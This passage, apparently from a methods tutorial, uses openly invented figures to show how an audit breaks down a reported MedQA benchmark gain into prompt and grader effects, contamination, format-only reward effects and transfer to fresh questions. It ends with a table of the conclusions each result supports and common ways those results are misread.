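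Finally, the auditor repeats the correct-letter and format-only runs on a model from another family. They have to redo the earlier steps too, because this model has its own prompt problems and training cutoff. In the invented audit, it gains 6 points on the cleaned MedQA test and 4.5 on the fresh test, with half a point from format alone. This makes it less likely that the first model's gains came from a quirk of its family, but it doesn't rule out recall of MedQA answers.

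### Accounting for the 14 points

| Part of the reported gain (invented) | Points | What the auditor can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Disappeared when the base model got a fair prompt and grader | 5 | How much came from the prompt and how much from the grader |
| Disappeared with the near-copies of training questions | 1 | Whether the model memorized them or learned the facts in them |
| Also appeared with a format-only reward | 1.5 | Whether training elicited knowledge or fixed remaining layout problems |
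| Appeared on MedQA but not on the matched fresh test | 2 | Whether it was recall, habits suited to MedQA, or chance |
| Needed the correct key and carried over to fresh questions | 4.5 | Whether the model learned medicine, learned shortcuts, or got better at using what it knew |

The last figure combines the 3.5 points by which the correct key beat the format-only reward on the fresh test with the 1 point that matching by difficulty explained. This assumes the effects are additive, which they may not be. The order of the steps also matters. If the auditor had run the format-only reward before correcting the prompt and grader, that reward would probably have accounted for part of the first 5 points.

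The audit has traced 6 points to measurement and overlap and narrowed down the causes of the other 8. The 2 points specific to MedQA have a margin of error of at least 4.5 points, so they may not be real. The auditor could divide the 4.5 points of the gain further by testing whether training made the model better at choosing answers when it sees only the options.

### What each pattern of results allows

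| Result | Conclusion it permits | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|
| The gain disappears with a fair prompt and grader | Training mainly changed how the model answers | The test was contaminated |
| A memorization probe finds nothing | The model did not reproduce the questions under that prompt | The model never saw the test |
| Both models score lower on the fresh test but gain as much there | Recall is unlikely to be the main cause of the gain | The lower scores prove that the gain came from memory |
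| The model gains on the old test only | The gain depends on something specific to that test, such as stored answers, style or difficulty | Recall is the only explanation |
| The model gains equally on matched old and fresh tests | The gain carries over to new questions | The model must have learned new medicine |
| Random rewards work as well as correct ones over several runs | The score gain is not evidence of learning from the key | The model must have memorized the test |
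| Only the correct key raises the score | Information in the key mattered for this model and recipe | The key taught the model medical reasoning |
| Wrong letters lower the score | Training on the letters can change the model's answers | Correct letters must have taught it medicine |
| Only one model family gains | The effect depends on the base model, or on whether the recipe is stable for it | That family's data was contaminated |
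| The interval for the difference includes zero | The test can't settle whether there is a difference | There is no difference |
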